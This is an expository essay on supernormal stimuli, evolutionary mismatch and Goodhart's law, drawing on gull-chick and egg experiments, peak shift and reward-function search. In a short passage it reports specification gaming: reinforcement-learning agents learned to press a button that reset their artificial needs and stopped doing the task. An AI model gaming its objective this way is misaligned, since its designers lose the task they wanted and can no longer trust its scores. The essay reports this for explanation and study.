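# Supernormal stimuli, evolutionary mismatch and the exploitation of evolved rewards

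## Why evolution works through proxies

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of something an animal already responds to, and it draws a stronger response than the natural thing. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, peck more at a red knitting needle with white bands than at a lifelike model of the parent's head. Evolutionary mismatch is a broader idea. It occurs when a trait that helped an animal's ancestors does harm because the environment changed faster than the trait did. A standard example is a taste for sugar in a country full of cheap sweets. Animal behavior researchers developed the idea of the supernormal stimulus in the mid-twentieth century by studying birds and fish. Psychologists and writers on artificial intelligence have since used both ideas in arguments about food, pornography and commercial design.

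Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch both reflect a limit on what natural selection can do. It can give an animal responses to things that used to accompany reproductive success, but not a working desire for reproductive success itself. The animal may therefore respond to those things even when they no longer accompany reproductive success.

### Fitness, and why no animal can perceive it

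Fitness is an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations. It differs from health, happiness and the number of offspring an organism actually has, since a well-adapted bird may die in a storm before it breeds. Many philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a propensity, comparable to the fragility of a glass that never happens to break. It is hard to say exactly which propensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry gives a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which one organism has two offspring every year and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but after ten generations the steady line has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, members and the fluctuating line has 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243. (The entry prints 512 for the steady line, which is nine doublings.) An animal therefore could not determine its fitness even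 by counting all its young.

An organism also has to act before it can see the result, because the effect on its genetic contribution shows only generations later. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Origins of Domain Specificity* (1994), illustrate the difficulty with help between relatives. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r is their degree of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Suppose a favor would reduce a girl's reproduction by 3 units and increase her brother's by 4. Selection favors a tendency in her to refuse, because 3 is more than half of 4. It also favors a tendency in her brother to press for the favor, because half of 3 is less than 4, and a tendency in their mother to urge it, because she is equally related to both children and 3 is less than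 4. The girl cannot work out the right amount of help from anything she can observe, and the people best placed to teach her have evolved to encourage her to give more.

Natural selection works without anyone knowing why a design succeeds. Animals with slightly different inherited designs live and breed over thousands of generations, and the designs that leave more copies become common.

An intelligent animal could still want descendants and reason out how to have them. In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) model when that would work. Their agent must accept or refuse an option, such as a meal that is risky to get. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses, so the best policy is to accept whenever p − q is above zero. The agent doesn't know p or q and has only an estimate, δ, of the difference. If surviving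 to reproduce has a utility of 1 and eating in itself has a utility of y, the agent accepts whenever y + δ is above zero. When its estimates are flawless, the best value of y is zero, and an agent that cares only about reproducing does better than any agent that also enjoys food. When the estimates are faulty, some other value of y does better. For example, an agent whose estimates are always 0.1 too low decides correctly if y is 0.1.

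Better estimates would remove the need for the pleasure, but they are hard to evolve. A mutation can easily make an appetite a little stronger or weaker, but it is far harder to build in the knowledge behind the appetite, such as how vitamin A affects health or that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth.

### Sweetness, from cue to habit

A cue is a perceptible feature that an animal uses to judge something it cannot perceive directly. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the human response to sweetness as an inherited rule to eat anything that tastes sweet at once. The rule was useful where food was scarce and sweetness marked energy-rich food such as ripe fruit. The paper offers this as a classic illustration and does not test it. Its account of ancestral conditions is an inference, as it must be for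 any adaptation, because calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about the past, as Symons (1990) pointed out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*.

A rule such as "if sweet, then eat" works mostly through reward rather than reflex. Suppose a monkey finds an unfamiliar fruit tree. It bites a red fruit, and the sweet taste makes it more likely to repeat what it just did, an effect it did not have to learn. It bites a green fruit and gets little sugar. Over a few visits, the color red becomes attractive because it predicts the sweet taste, then the sight of the tree because it predicts red fruit, then the path because it predicts the tree. Eventually the monkey sets off down the path out of habit. Psychologists call inherited rewards, such as the sweet taste, primary, and learned predictors of them, such as the path, secondary.

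Sweetness is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that earns reward in place of the goal itself. It is two steps removed from fitness, because it indicates energy, and energy is only a means to survival and breeding. An animal's evolved reward function is the full set of inherited rules that determine which experiences reinforce its behavior. Liking is the pleasure of having something, and wanting is the pull toward getting it. The two can diverge. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) starts from psychologists' reports that people choose according to the satisfaction they anticipate, which routinely exceeds what they then experience.

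### Selection over generations, learning within a life

The monkey's taste for sugar is useful wherever there are fruit trees, but its knowledge of the path is useful only in one valley. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, explains that this division exists because a long evolutionary history has established that food is advantageous, but only the individual can find out where the food is. The simulation in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) combines evolution and learning. Its agents inherit mutated copies of a parent's reward function, learn during life to collect as much of that reward as they can, and die of hunger or old age.

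Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the relation between the two levels a formal statement. They used reinforcement learning, the branch of computing that deals with programs that learn from reward. Of all the reward functions an agent could have, the optimal one is the one whose learner achieves the highest average fitness over a range of environments. In a follow-up, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it like this:

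$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

- A is the agent, with its senses and its way of learning.
- R<sub>A</sub> is the set of reward functions that such an agent could have, and r<sub>A</sub> is any one of them.
- E is an environment, and P gives the probability of each environment.
- h is a history: everything that happens when the agent, learning from r<sub>A</sub>, lives out one life in E. The angle brackets stand for that life.
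- F(h) is the fitness that the life achieves.
- Each 𝔼 is an average, the inner one over possible lives in one environment and the outer one over environments.
- "arg max" picks out the reward function with the highest result, r<sub>A</sub>*.

The agent never sees F. It sees only its rewards.

The set R<sub>A</sub> includes a reward function equal to fitness, so the best function in the set can never do worse than that one. In simulation it did much better. Singh and his coauthors placed an agent in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another, and moved the corners from one lifetime to the next. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave an agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty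 and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so it penalized thirst. Every function that outperformed the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents kept drinking and ate too little when the reward for relieving thirst was too large. Each agent still had to learn where the water was.

A penalty for thirst is useful because an agent has only a short life in which to learn. Singh and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited time in an unchanging world, and a learning method guaranteed to reach the best policy, could manage with a reward for fitness alone. They regard even sex as only a predictor of evolutionary success, though a closer one than childhood play.

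A reward function that scores highest under the formula may still do badly in an environment outside P, and for evolved animals P includes only past environments. Suppose one reward function yields a fitness of 10 in every past environment and 0 in some new one, while another yields 9 everywhere. The first ranks higher because the new environment has probability zero, so fitness there doesn't affect the average. An environment that occurred in a thousandth of past lives has a thousandth of the weight.

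Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, had reached much the same view without the algebra. They describe the environment to which a trait is adapted as a statistical composite of ancestral conditions, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected fitness, rather than a particular place or period. Their example of a misleading cue comes from the Israeli kibbutz. Humans appear to lose sexual interest in people with whom they spent their first years. In ancestral groups this would mostly have prevented incest, because small children who grew up together were usually kin. On the kibbutz, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, so the cue no longer indicated kinship, but as adults they still showed little sexual interest in one another.

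A reward function can still be useful in a new environment. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a computer search to find reward functions that help an agent learn two puzzle tasks. The selected function also helped on a third task not used in the search. Metoyer then added an action that instantly satisfied all the agent's artificial needs, and retrained the agent on one of the original puzzles. Its success rate, averaged over training, was 0.136 with the new action and 0.829 without it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in nature, other members of the population also evolve and learn, which changes what benefits each individual, so the evolution of rewards has no fixed end point.

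### How the ideas came together

People who manage by numbers have the same problem. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target, as when a school judged on test scores drills its pupils on the test. The corresponding term in artificial intelligence is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. In an earlier experiment by Metoyer, agents rewarded for satisfying artificial needs learned to press a button that reset the needs, and stopped solving the task.

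Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch student of animal behavior, coined the term "supernormal stimulus" for what he saw in gulls, songbirds and sticklebacks, and described the effect in *The Study of Instinct* (1951). He was studying what triggers a response, not proposing a theory of modern life. The step toward such a theory came largely from Tooby and Cosmides. Biologists such as Austin Hughes, writing in 1987, had argued that any biological explanation of a widespread present-day behavior must show how it contributes to fitness now. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) replied with a line that is still quoted: individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* page illustrates the difference with food. If taste tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few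 micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

A chess program only executes instructions, but it is fair to describe it as maximizing its chances of winning because it estimates those chances for each new position. Taste includes no estimate of how eating a cheeseburger would affect fitness, so it can't be described as maximizing fitness in the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, brought the two lines of thought together for general readers in 2007 blog posts. One called a candy bar a superstimulus because it has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any ancestral food. Another, now on the site Read the Sequences, described human taste as adapted to near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but now surrounded by cheap chocolate and advertisements. The Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett gave a similar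 account of junk food in *Waistland* (2007). Her *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) extended it to sex, romance, territory and entertainment, and argued that such stimuli govern people as powerfully as they govern other animals. Tinbergen's experiments are not enough to support that claim. They show that an exaggerated cue can beat a natural one in certain animals, but not how much of human behavior works the same way.

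### Harm to fitness, to health and by one's own judgment

Writers on mismatch often fail to distinguish different kinds of harm. Yong and colleagues list ultralow fertility, obesity and loneliness together. Low fertility reduces fitness, but it need not make anyone ill, and a couple who use contraception because they want two children rather than eight may be content. Obesity damages health, but an illness that begins after a person's children have grown up may have little effect on fitness. Loneliness can also damage health, but the main objection to it is that lonely people judge their own lives to be going worse.

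That last standard applies only to creatures that can judge their own lives, and it is a poor guide to causes. Samuelson and Swinkels describe a diner who orders the steak and feels that it would have been better never to have entered the restaurant. They accept that an ancient appetite in a world of plentiful food explains why many people struggle not to eat too much, but they show that such a conflict could also evolve in an unchanging environment. If an animal judges the dangers of a hunt more reliably than the risk of a future famine, selection can favor discomfort at leaving available food uneaten. The discomfort makes the animal eat that food without driving it out on reckless hunts. The diner's regret alone is therefore not enough to show a mismatch.

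## Why an exaggerated cue can beat the natural one

Animals often respond to a few features of an object and ignore the rest. In spring a male three-spined stickleback turns red underneath, claims a territory and fights other males that enter it. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes putting model fish into more than 20 such territories. The males attacked crude models with red bellies much more intensely than models without red, however realistic. They also courted a rough dummy with a swollen belly, like that of a female full of eggs, but responded little to a real dead stickleback with a normal belly. Tinbergen called such features sign stimuli.

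When only a few features control a response, an artificial object can have stronger versions of those features than the natural one. Tinbergen found the most famous example in herring gulls.

### The red rod and the corrected data

Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot near the tip of the lower half of the parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen recounts an early test by the German zoologist Friedrich Goethe, who offered chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its red spot painted yellow. Two chicks from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red spot and 26 times at the other.

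In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported showing newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. A head with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The chicks pecked most at the "red needle", a long, thin rod with three white bands near its pointed tip.

Tinbergen also tested the color of the spot, using cardboard heads with patches of various colors. Textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen attributed this to having shown the red-patched head more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures. His later accounts no longer mentioned the adjustment and instead described an experiment he never carried out, in which he showed every head equally often.

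According to Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, the evidence survived because Tinbergen left his data sheets and models at Leiden University when he moved to Oxford. Students on ten Cate's course suggested repeating the work. They and ten Cate first copied the original design, in which the red-patched head appeared more often than the others, and again red was not the favorite. When they then showed all the heads equally often, red came first and the other heads kept their earlier order. Red had ranked lower before because the extra showings made the chicks lose interest in it.

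Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, but his readers could not know he had made one. *Nature* headlined its news report "Classical behavioural studies flawed", as the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009) records. The flaw concerned the color of a spot on an otherwise normal bill and did not affect the comparison between the head and the rod. That comparison had a different weakness, because Tinbergen and Perdeck had not tested the difference statistically.

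### Which features of the rod matter

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, ran that test on a close relative of the herring gull. The 31 chicks hatched in incubators and had never seen a parent. Each chick saw three objects in random order: a banded red rod and two flat card models of an adult's head, one in profile and one viewed from below. The chicks averaged 21.7 pecks per 30 seconds at the rod, 17.1 at the profile and 16.2 at the view from below. They pecked the rod more than either card by a statistically significant margin, but the difference between the cards was not significant.

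Ross-Smith included the view from below to test Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation of the rod's appeal. They supposed that a newly hatched chick, crouching under its parent, first sees the bill from underneath, where it looks narrow and the spot looks like a long red streak. The rod might then be an exaggerated version of that first view. If so, the card showing the view from below should have drawn more pecks than the profile, but it drew slightly fewer. The chicks did aim better at it, missing the red spot with only 11% of their pecks, compared with 19% on the profile, where most of the stray pecks went to the eye. The angle may help a chick aim without making it peck more. The rod's advantage also grew with age, although Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick would see the bill from below only at its first feeding.

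Ross-Smith then tested the rod's features individually. One group of 22 chicks saw card heads with one of the rod's features added, and another group of 22 saw card heads with all of its features except one. The table gives the average number of pecks per 30 seconds.

| Feature of the rod | Head with only this feature | Head with all the features except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Three white bands | 17.1 | 14.1 |
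| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Double length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Ordinary head, same group of chicks* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Rod, same group of chicks* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The white bands matter most, followed by the red color. In the first group the effects nearly add up, which ethologists call heterogeneous summation. The four features raised pecking by 10.95 in total when Ross-Smith added them one at a time, and the whole rod raised it by 10.5. If the four features account for the whole difference, it matters little that the rod was solid and the heads were flat. In the second group, the chicks pecked nearly as much at the ordinary head as at the rod. Ross-Smith suggests that a series of highly attractive models had raised their pecking in general, perhaps close to its maximum.

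The bands are a serious problem for Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation, because no gull's bill shows three white bands from any angle. They replied that the bands add contrast. That may be true, but contrast matters because of the chick's eyesight, regardless of where the chick is sitting.

Results from other gulls are mixed. Hailman (1962), in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, tested a species whose adults have no red spot. Nine chicks averaged 20.7 pecks a minute at a long, thin bill and 26.8 at a normal one, a difference that could be due to chance. The chicks came from nests and ranged from newly hatched to nearly fledged, so the older ones may have learned what a real bill looks like. Ross-Smith cites later studies in which laughing gulls and other species without a spot did prefer some exaggerated stimuli.

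Ross-Smith favors another explanation, that the rod looks like food. Gulls give very young chicks more soft prey, such as worms and small fish. On the island of Flat Holm, where Ross-Smith worked, chicks often regurgitated reddish, segmented ragworms. In separate feeding tests, chicks chose food that shared the rod's stripes, color or thinness. Ross-Smith also cites a study of ring-billed gulls whose chicks peeped at model heads but pecked at rods in near silence, as though they took the rods for food. Related birds may have similar preferences. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* compares tern and herring gull chicks and suggests that the terns are specially adapted to respond to fish-like objects in a parent's beak.

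The rival view, which Ross-Smith takes from the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, is that the preference has no function and the rod just happens to excite the chick's nervous system more than a bill does. One of Ross-Smith's results fits this view better than the food explanation. Worms have segments along their whole length, yet chicks showed no overall preference for fully banded strips of card over strips with three bands. Ross-Smith replies that parents deliver food in a lump, in which only a few segments may be visible. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Chicks also pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimeters thick and at bands 2 to 3 millimeters wide, which fits both views because these preferences could reflect the size of a worm or the size of detail that a chick's eye picks up best.

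The two explanations can both be partly right. The study of terns explains the chicks' response to movement by the general efficiency of the eye, and their strong response to blue by a diet of fish. For the rod, the food explanation has somewhat better support because it correctly predicted what chicks would eat. The by-product explanation is harder to test because it is compatible with almost any preference.

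### Giant eggs

Adult birds also prefer exaggerated objects. Tinbergen noted that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will sit on rounded objects of widely varying size and color. In *The Study of Instinct* he described an oystercatcher that tried to sit on an egg far too big for it while a normal egg lay nearby. Ross-Smith's survey also lists supernormal responses to eggs in herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

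Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends studied these preferences on a much larger scale. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about 200 dummy eggs he decorated with different patterns, along with others that were flat, square or gigantic. He and his students swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. No gull tried to retrieve a flat egg from beside the nest, and square ones were unpopular, but the birds did everything they could to retrieve a big object with rounded corners. The same account reports that spots and color made little difference, although Ross-Smith's survey includes egg color among the features that can produce a supernormal response.

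Baerends continued this work with Rudolf Drent and others for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, emphasizes their method of offering each bird a choice between two dummies. A gull that sits on a giant egg when it has nothing else may only be tolerating it, so the test for a size preference is whether the gull chooses the giant egg over a normal one.

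The giant egg is also a simpler case than the rod, which combines several features, including one that no natural bill has. A giant egg differs from a real one mainly in size, and real eggs vary in size too, so the preference extends beyond the natural range in a single direction. Psychologists have studied this kind of preference in the laboratory since the 1950s.

### Generalization and peak shift

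Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking at a disk lit with yellow-green light of 550 nanometers. It will also peck at other wavelengths, such as 540 and 560, but less often the further they are from 550. A graph of its response against wavelength, called a generalization gradient, peaks at 550. Some generalization is useful because an animal rarely meets exactly the same stimulus twice.

If a pigeon also learns that a nearby color brings no food, its strongest response shifts past the rewarded color, away from the unrewarded one. This effect of discrimination training is called peak shift. The psychologist Harley Hanson demonstrated it in experiments published in the late 1950s, which Livesey and McLaren (2009) recount. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometers and withheld reward at another wavelength. When the unrewarded light was slightly longer in wavelength, such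 as 560, the pigeons later pecked most at about 540, a color for which they had never received food.

Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward creates a hill of excitation around one stimulus, the absence of reward creates a smaller hill of inhibition around the other, and the animal responds to the difference. Let x be the distance from the rewarded stimulus along some scale, such as wavelength. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, and give both hills the bell shape of a Gaussian curve of width 1, with the inhibitory hill half as high. The response is then

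$$R(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$$

| Stimulus, x | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response is highest at about x = 0.29. At the rewarded stimulus, the excitatory curve is level and the inhibitory curve slopes steeply down, so a small step to the right removes a good deal of inhibition but almost no excitation. Further out, excitation falls too, and by x = 1 the response is well below its value at the rewarded stimulus. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) accordingly describes peak shift as a directional but limited preference.

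The model also predicts that a more distant unrewarded stimulus will shift the peak less. Moving it from −1 to −2 reduces the shift from 0.29 to about 0.11, and Hanson's pigeons showed the same tendency. But the model gets the height of the peak wrong. Subtraction can only lower the response, yet Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their preferred color than pigeons with no discrimination training pecked at theirs. Psychologists call this increase behavioral contrast, and *Peak shift, prototypicality and aesthetic preference* treats it as a separate phenomenon that discussions of peak shift often conflate with the shift itself.

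Bumblebees show a weak version of the shift. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) trained bees on artificial flowers, with sugar water in one color and plain water in another. They then offered flowers in six colors ranging from green to blue, none containing sugar. The bees went to an unfamiliar color just beyond the rewarded one about as often as to the rewarded color itself. In a further experiment, they trained bees on the rewarded color alone to remove the inhibitory hill, and the peak shift disappeared.

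### Brighter, larger and merely different

The hill-shaped gradient describes some kinds of change better than others. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found two main patterns. When a change rearranges stimulation but keeps the total amount constant, as when a light changes color without getting brighter, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger at the peak. When the amount of stimulation changes, as when a sound gets louder, the response often keeps rising, and some unfamiliar stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar one.

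A toy example shows how the difference could arise. Suppose an eye has a red receptor and a green receptor, and the animal's response is twice the red receptor's activity. A familiar red light produces 10 units of activity in the red receptor and none in the green, so the response is 20. If the light turns partly green without becoming brighter, the red receptor's activity might fall to 7 and the green receptor's rise to 3, which lowers the response to 14. If the light stays red but becomes 50% brighter, the red receptor's activity rises to 15 and the response to 30. The animal responds more to the brighter light, even though it has never seen one, because the same connection now carries a larger signal.

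A light brighter than the familiar one can draw a stronger response, whereas a theory based on similarity alone would predict a weaker one. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, concludes that such theories are hard to reconcile with data on intensity, but that several simple models account for the data if they represent sensory input realistically.

No real response can rise forever. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a gradient open-ended if the response does not decline within the tested range, and a wider range might reveal a peak. With the gull rods, pecking rose from 13.3 per 30 seconds at a thickness of 1 millimeter to 18.6 at 3 millimeters, but was down to 15.7 at 12 millimeters. A test that stopped at 3 millimeters could have suggested that thicker is always better.

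Ethologists studied supernormal stimuli, mostly through untrained responses in the field, while psychologists studied peak shift in trained laboratory animals. Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between the two effects. Gradients have the same shapes whether a response is learned or inherited, and Ghirlanda and Enquist attribute the bias in both cases to interference between stimuli that call for a response and stimuli that do not. The experimenter presents both kinds to the pigeon, while natural selection would have shaped a gull's inherited preference in a past environment that contained both.

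Peak shift fits the gulls' preference for large eggs better than the chicks' preference for the banded rod. Ancestral gulls plausibly had to distinguish eggs from pebbles and other small objects, which could have shifted their preference toward larger sizes. It is much less clear what ancestral chicks had to ignore that would have shifted their preference toward white bands. Ross-Smith reports a related objection that peak shift can only exaggerate existing features, whereas supernormal responses can extend to entirely new ones.

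### Why selection leaves the preference in place

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, explained why natural selection may not correct a preference for eggs too large to hatch. Selection is often asymmetrical, either because mistakes in one direction do more harm than mistakes in the other, or because animals never meet the stimuli that would lead to mistakes in the other direction.

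Suppose a gull's eggs are 65 to 75 millimeters long and the other objects near the nest are smaller. One gull inherits a tendency to retrieve the object closest to 70 millimeters long, and another inherits a tendency to retrieve the largest object. Both will always choose an egg over a pebble. The second gull may even do slightly better, if larger eggs tend to produce stronger chicks. Their difference in preference matters only when someone puts a giant dummy egg beside the nest, which nobody did before Tinbergen and his successors. In Singh and colleagues' formula, an environment containing the giant egg has probability zero.

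There can be a similar effect even where animals meet both kinds of stimulus, if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a gull that ignores a real egg loses a chick, while one that retrieves a large round stone wastes only a little effort, selection will favor retrieving large objects even when they might not be eggs. The preferred size need not be the most common or even the best.

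Staddon's explanation requires some pressure in the direction of the exaggeration, but in 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak argued that a bias can arise without it. They used small artificial neural networks, programs in which a grid of simulated receptors sends signals through adjustable connections to a single output, the response. They changed the connections at random and kept the networks that best distinguished one simple bird-like image from others. These networks also responded strongly to some new images, sometimes more strongly than to the image they had evolved to recognize. Enquist and Arak called these biases hidden preferences because they can't be seen until the right stimulus appears.

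This happens because a few examples leave most of a network's behavior undetermined. Many different sets of connections can solve the same recognition problem but respond differently to stimuli outside it. Selection keeps any set that works, along with its responses to those other stimuli. This could explain the chicks' response to the white bands, since no parent had them and chicks were never selected to ignore them. But the argument implies only that an animal will have some hidden preferences, not which ones. The early networks were also tiny and had to classify very few images. A real animal must recognize thousands of objects, and each of those tasks further limits how it can respond to new ones.

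White bands make chicks peck more, but adult gulls may not have evolved them because, Ross-Smith suggests, the extra pecking could do harm. Pecking uses energy, and a chick that cannot stop pecking at the bill may be slow to turn to the food. A gull's mate also responds to the spot. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged the red spot of one bird in each of several pairs of yellow-legged gulls, and the birds' partners doubled their feeding effort. A pigment that reflects a bird's condition may be more useful to its mate than a white band that does not. The natural cue is a compromise between several demands, so an experimenter can easily make one that meets a single demand better. Cuckoos and courting males can also exploit this gap between the usual cue and the most effective one.

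### Infant faces and the size of the effect

Human adults respond to a set of features that Konrad Lorenz called the baby schema: a large head, a round face, a high forehead and big eyes. Lorenz proposed that these features look cute and motivate people to provide care. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 with photographs of real infants. They altered the proportions of each face to make two realistic versions, one with stronger baby features and one with weaker ones. Then 122 students rated how cute each infant was and how much they wanted to take care of it. The faces with stronger baby features scored higher on both questions than the unaltered photographs, as one would expect of a supernormal stimulus.

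The experiment is good evidence that these features influence people's judgments, but weaker evidence that an artificial stimulus can override them. The altered faces still looked like ordinary babies, so none was the equivalent of a giant egg, and the students only rated photographs and did not have to look after anyone. The ratings may reflect an inherited response, but they could also reflect the many babies, dolls and cartoons that adults have seen.

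People can also produce a peak shift by reasoning. *Peak shift and rules in human generalization* (2018) reports two experiments in which people learned that a certain color predicted an outcome and then judged other colors. The shape of each person's gradient closely matched the rule they reported using. Someone who has concluded that bluer colors make the outcome more likely will respond most to the bluest color available, and averaging such people with others can produce a shifted peak like the pigeons'. Livesey and McLaren found that people could start by judging physical similarity and switch to a rule they could state as the test gave them more information. A human preference for an exaggerated stimulus therefore does not by itself show that the mechanism is the one found in gulls. The philosophers Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing have criticized, on broader grounds, applying the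 concept of supernormal stimuli to human culture.

The effects are often modest. In Ross-Smith's three experiments, the rod beat the same model head by 27%, 101% and 9%, and the last difference was not statistically significant. In the worked example, the best stimulus beats the rewarded one by about 6%. Ghirlanda and Enquist's review suggests that larger effects are more likely when a stimulus becomes more intense than when it changes in kind.

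A small preference can matter a lot when an animal must choose one thing over another. A chick that pecks 27% more at a rod could still peck at its parent often enough to get fed, but a gull that slightly prefers a giant egg may sit on it and leave its own to go cold.

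## Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

A gull's preference for large eggs fails only when someone supplies an egg bigger than any gull could lay. Other preferences fail on ordinary objects, and some fail because another party gains from the failure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted such failures into kinds. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Optimization here means any process that keeps favoring whatever scores higher, such as natural selection or an animal picking through berries.

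Garrabrant had first proposed the four kinds in a 2017 blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*:

- **Regressional:** choosing by an imperfect proxy also favors its errors.
- **Extremal:** choosing by the proxy leads to extreme values, where the old relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** someone changes the proxy in a way that does not change the goal.
- **Adversarial:** another party with a different goal takes advantage of the proxy.

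The post illustrates the four ways with basketball. Height correlates with ability, but the best player may be only 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably be worse (regressional). The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8'11" and needed leg braces to walk (extremal). A person who wants to be taller won't grow by practicing basketball (causal). Aspiring professionals might lie about their height (adversarial).

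A forager that needs energy but can taste only sweetness faces the same problems. The cases below also include distribution shift, in which the environment changes without anyone optimizing anything.

### Selection error

Suppose the sweetness of a food equals its energy plus a random error. Energy and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an average of 0, so that 0 stands for an ordinary food. The expected energy of a food with sweetness s is then

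$$\mathbb{E}[\text{energy} \mid s] = \frac{1}{1+1}\,s = \frac{s}{2}$$

A food with a sweetness of 3 has an expected energy of 1.5. Foods this sweet usually have both above-average energy and a positive error, and because energy and error vary equally, each contributes half of the sweetness on average. At a sweetness of 4, the expected energy is 2, so the gap between sweetness and expected energy grows from 1.5 to 2.

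The forager should still choose the sweetest food, because expected energy rises with sweetness. If it picks a food with a sweetness score of 3 over one with a score of 2, it gains half a unit of energy on average, although the less sweet food has more energy about 31% of the time. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign kind of failure and the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical.

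*Embedded Agency* (2019), by contrast, describes it as probably the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to correct the estimate. The two views are compatible. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking of sweet foods, so the forager still makes the same errors when choosing among them. But the correction helps when it compares a sweet food with something it already knows. If a familiar root reliably provides 2 units of energy, a forager that doesn't correct its scores will leave the root for a berry that scores 3 but provides only 1.5 on average, losing half a unit.

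All this assumes that very large errors almost never happen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on how common such errors are. Suppose sweetness matches energy exactly, except that one food in a thousand is a strange berry with a sweetness of 10 and only average energy. A forager that samples 100 foods and eats the sweetest gets about 2.3 units of energy on average. A forager that samples 5,000 will almost certainly find a strange berry and get no more energy, on average, than if it had eaten at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, as it would be here if the berries were poisonous.

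### Exaggeration beyond the familiar range

Now suppose there are no errors, and energy equals sweetness up to 10. Beyond that, energy equals 20 minus sweetness.

| Sweetness | Energy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 |
| 18 | 2 |

If no natural food is sweeter than 10, every meal the forager and its ancestors ate fits the rule that sweeter is better. A forager that follows this rule and eats a food with a sweetness of 18 gets 2 units of energy, less than it would get from a bland food with a sweetness of 5. The preference for the giant egg is a failure of this kind, and peak shift is one way an animal could come to prefer such extremes.

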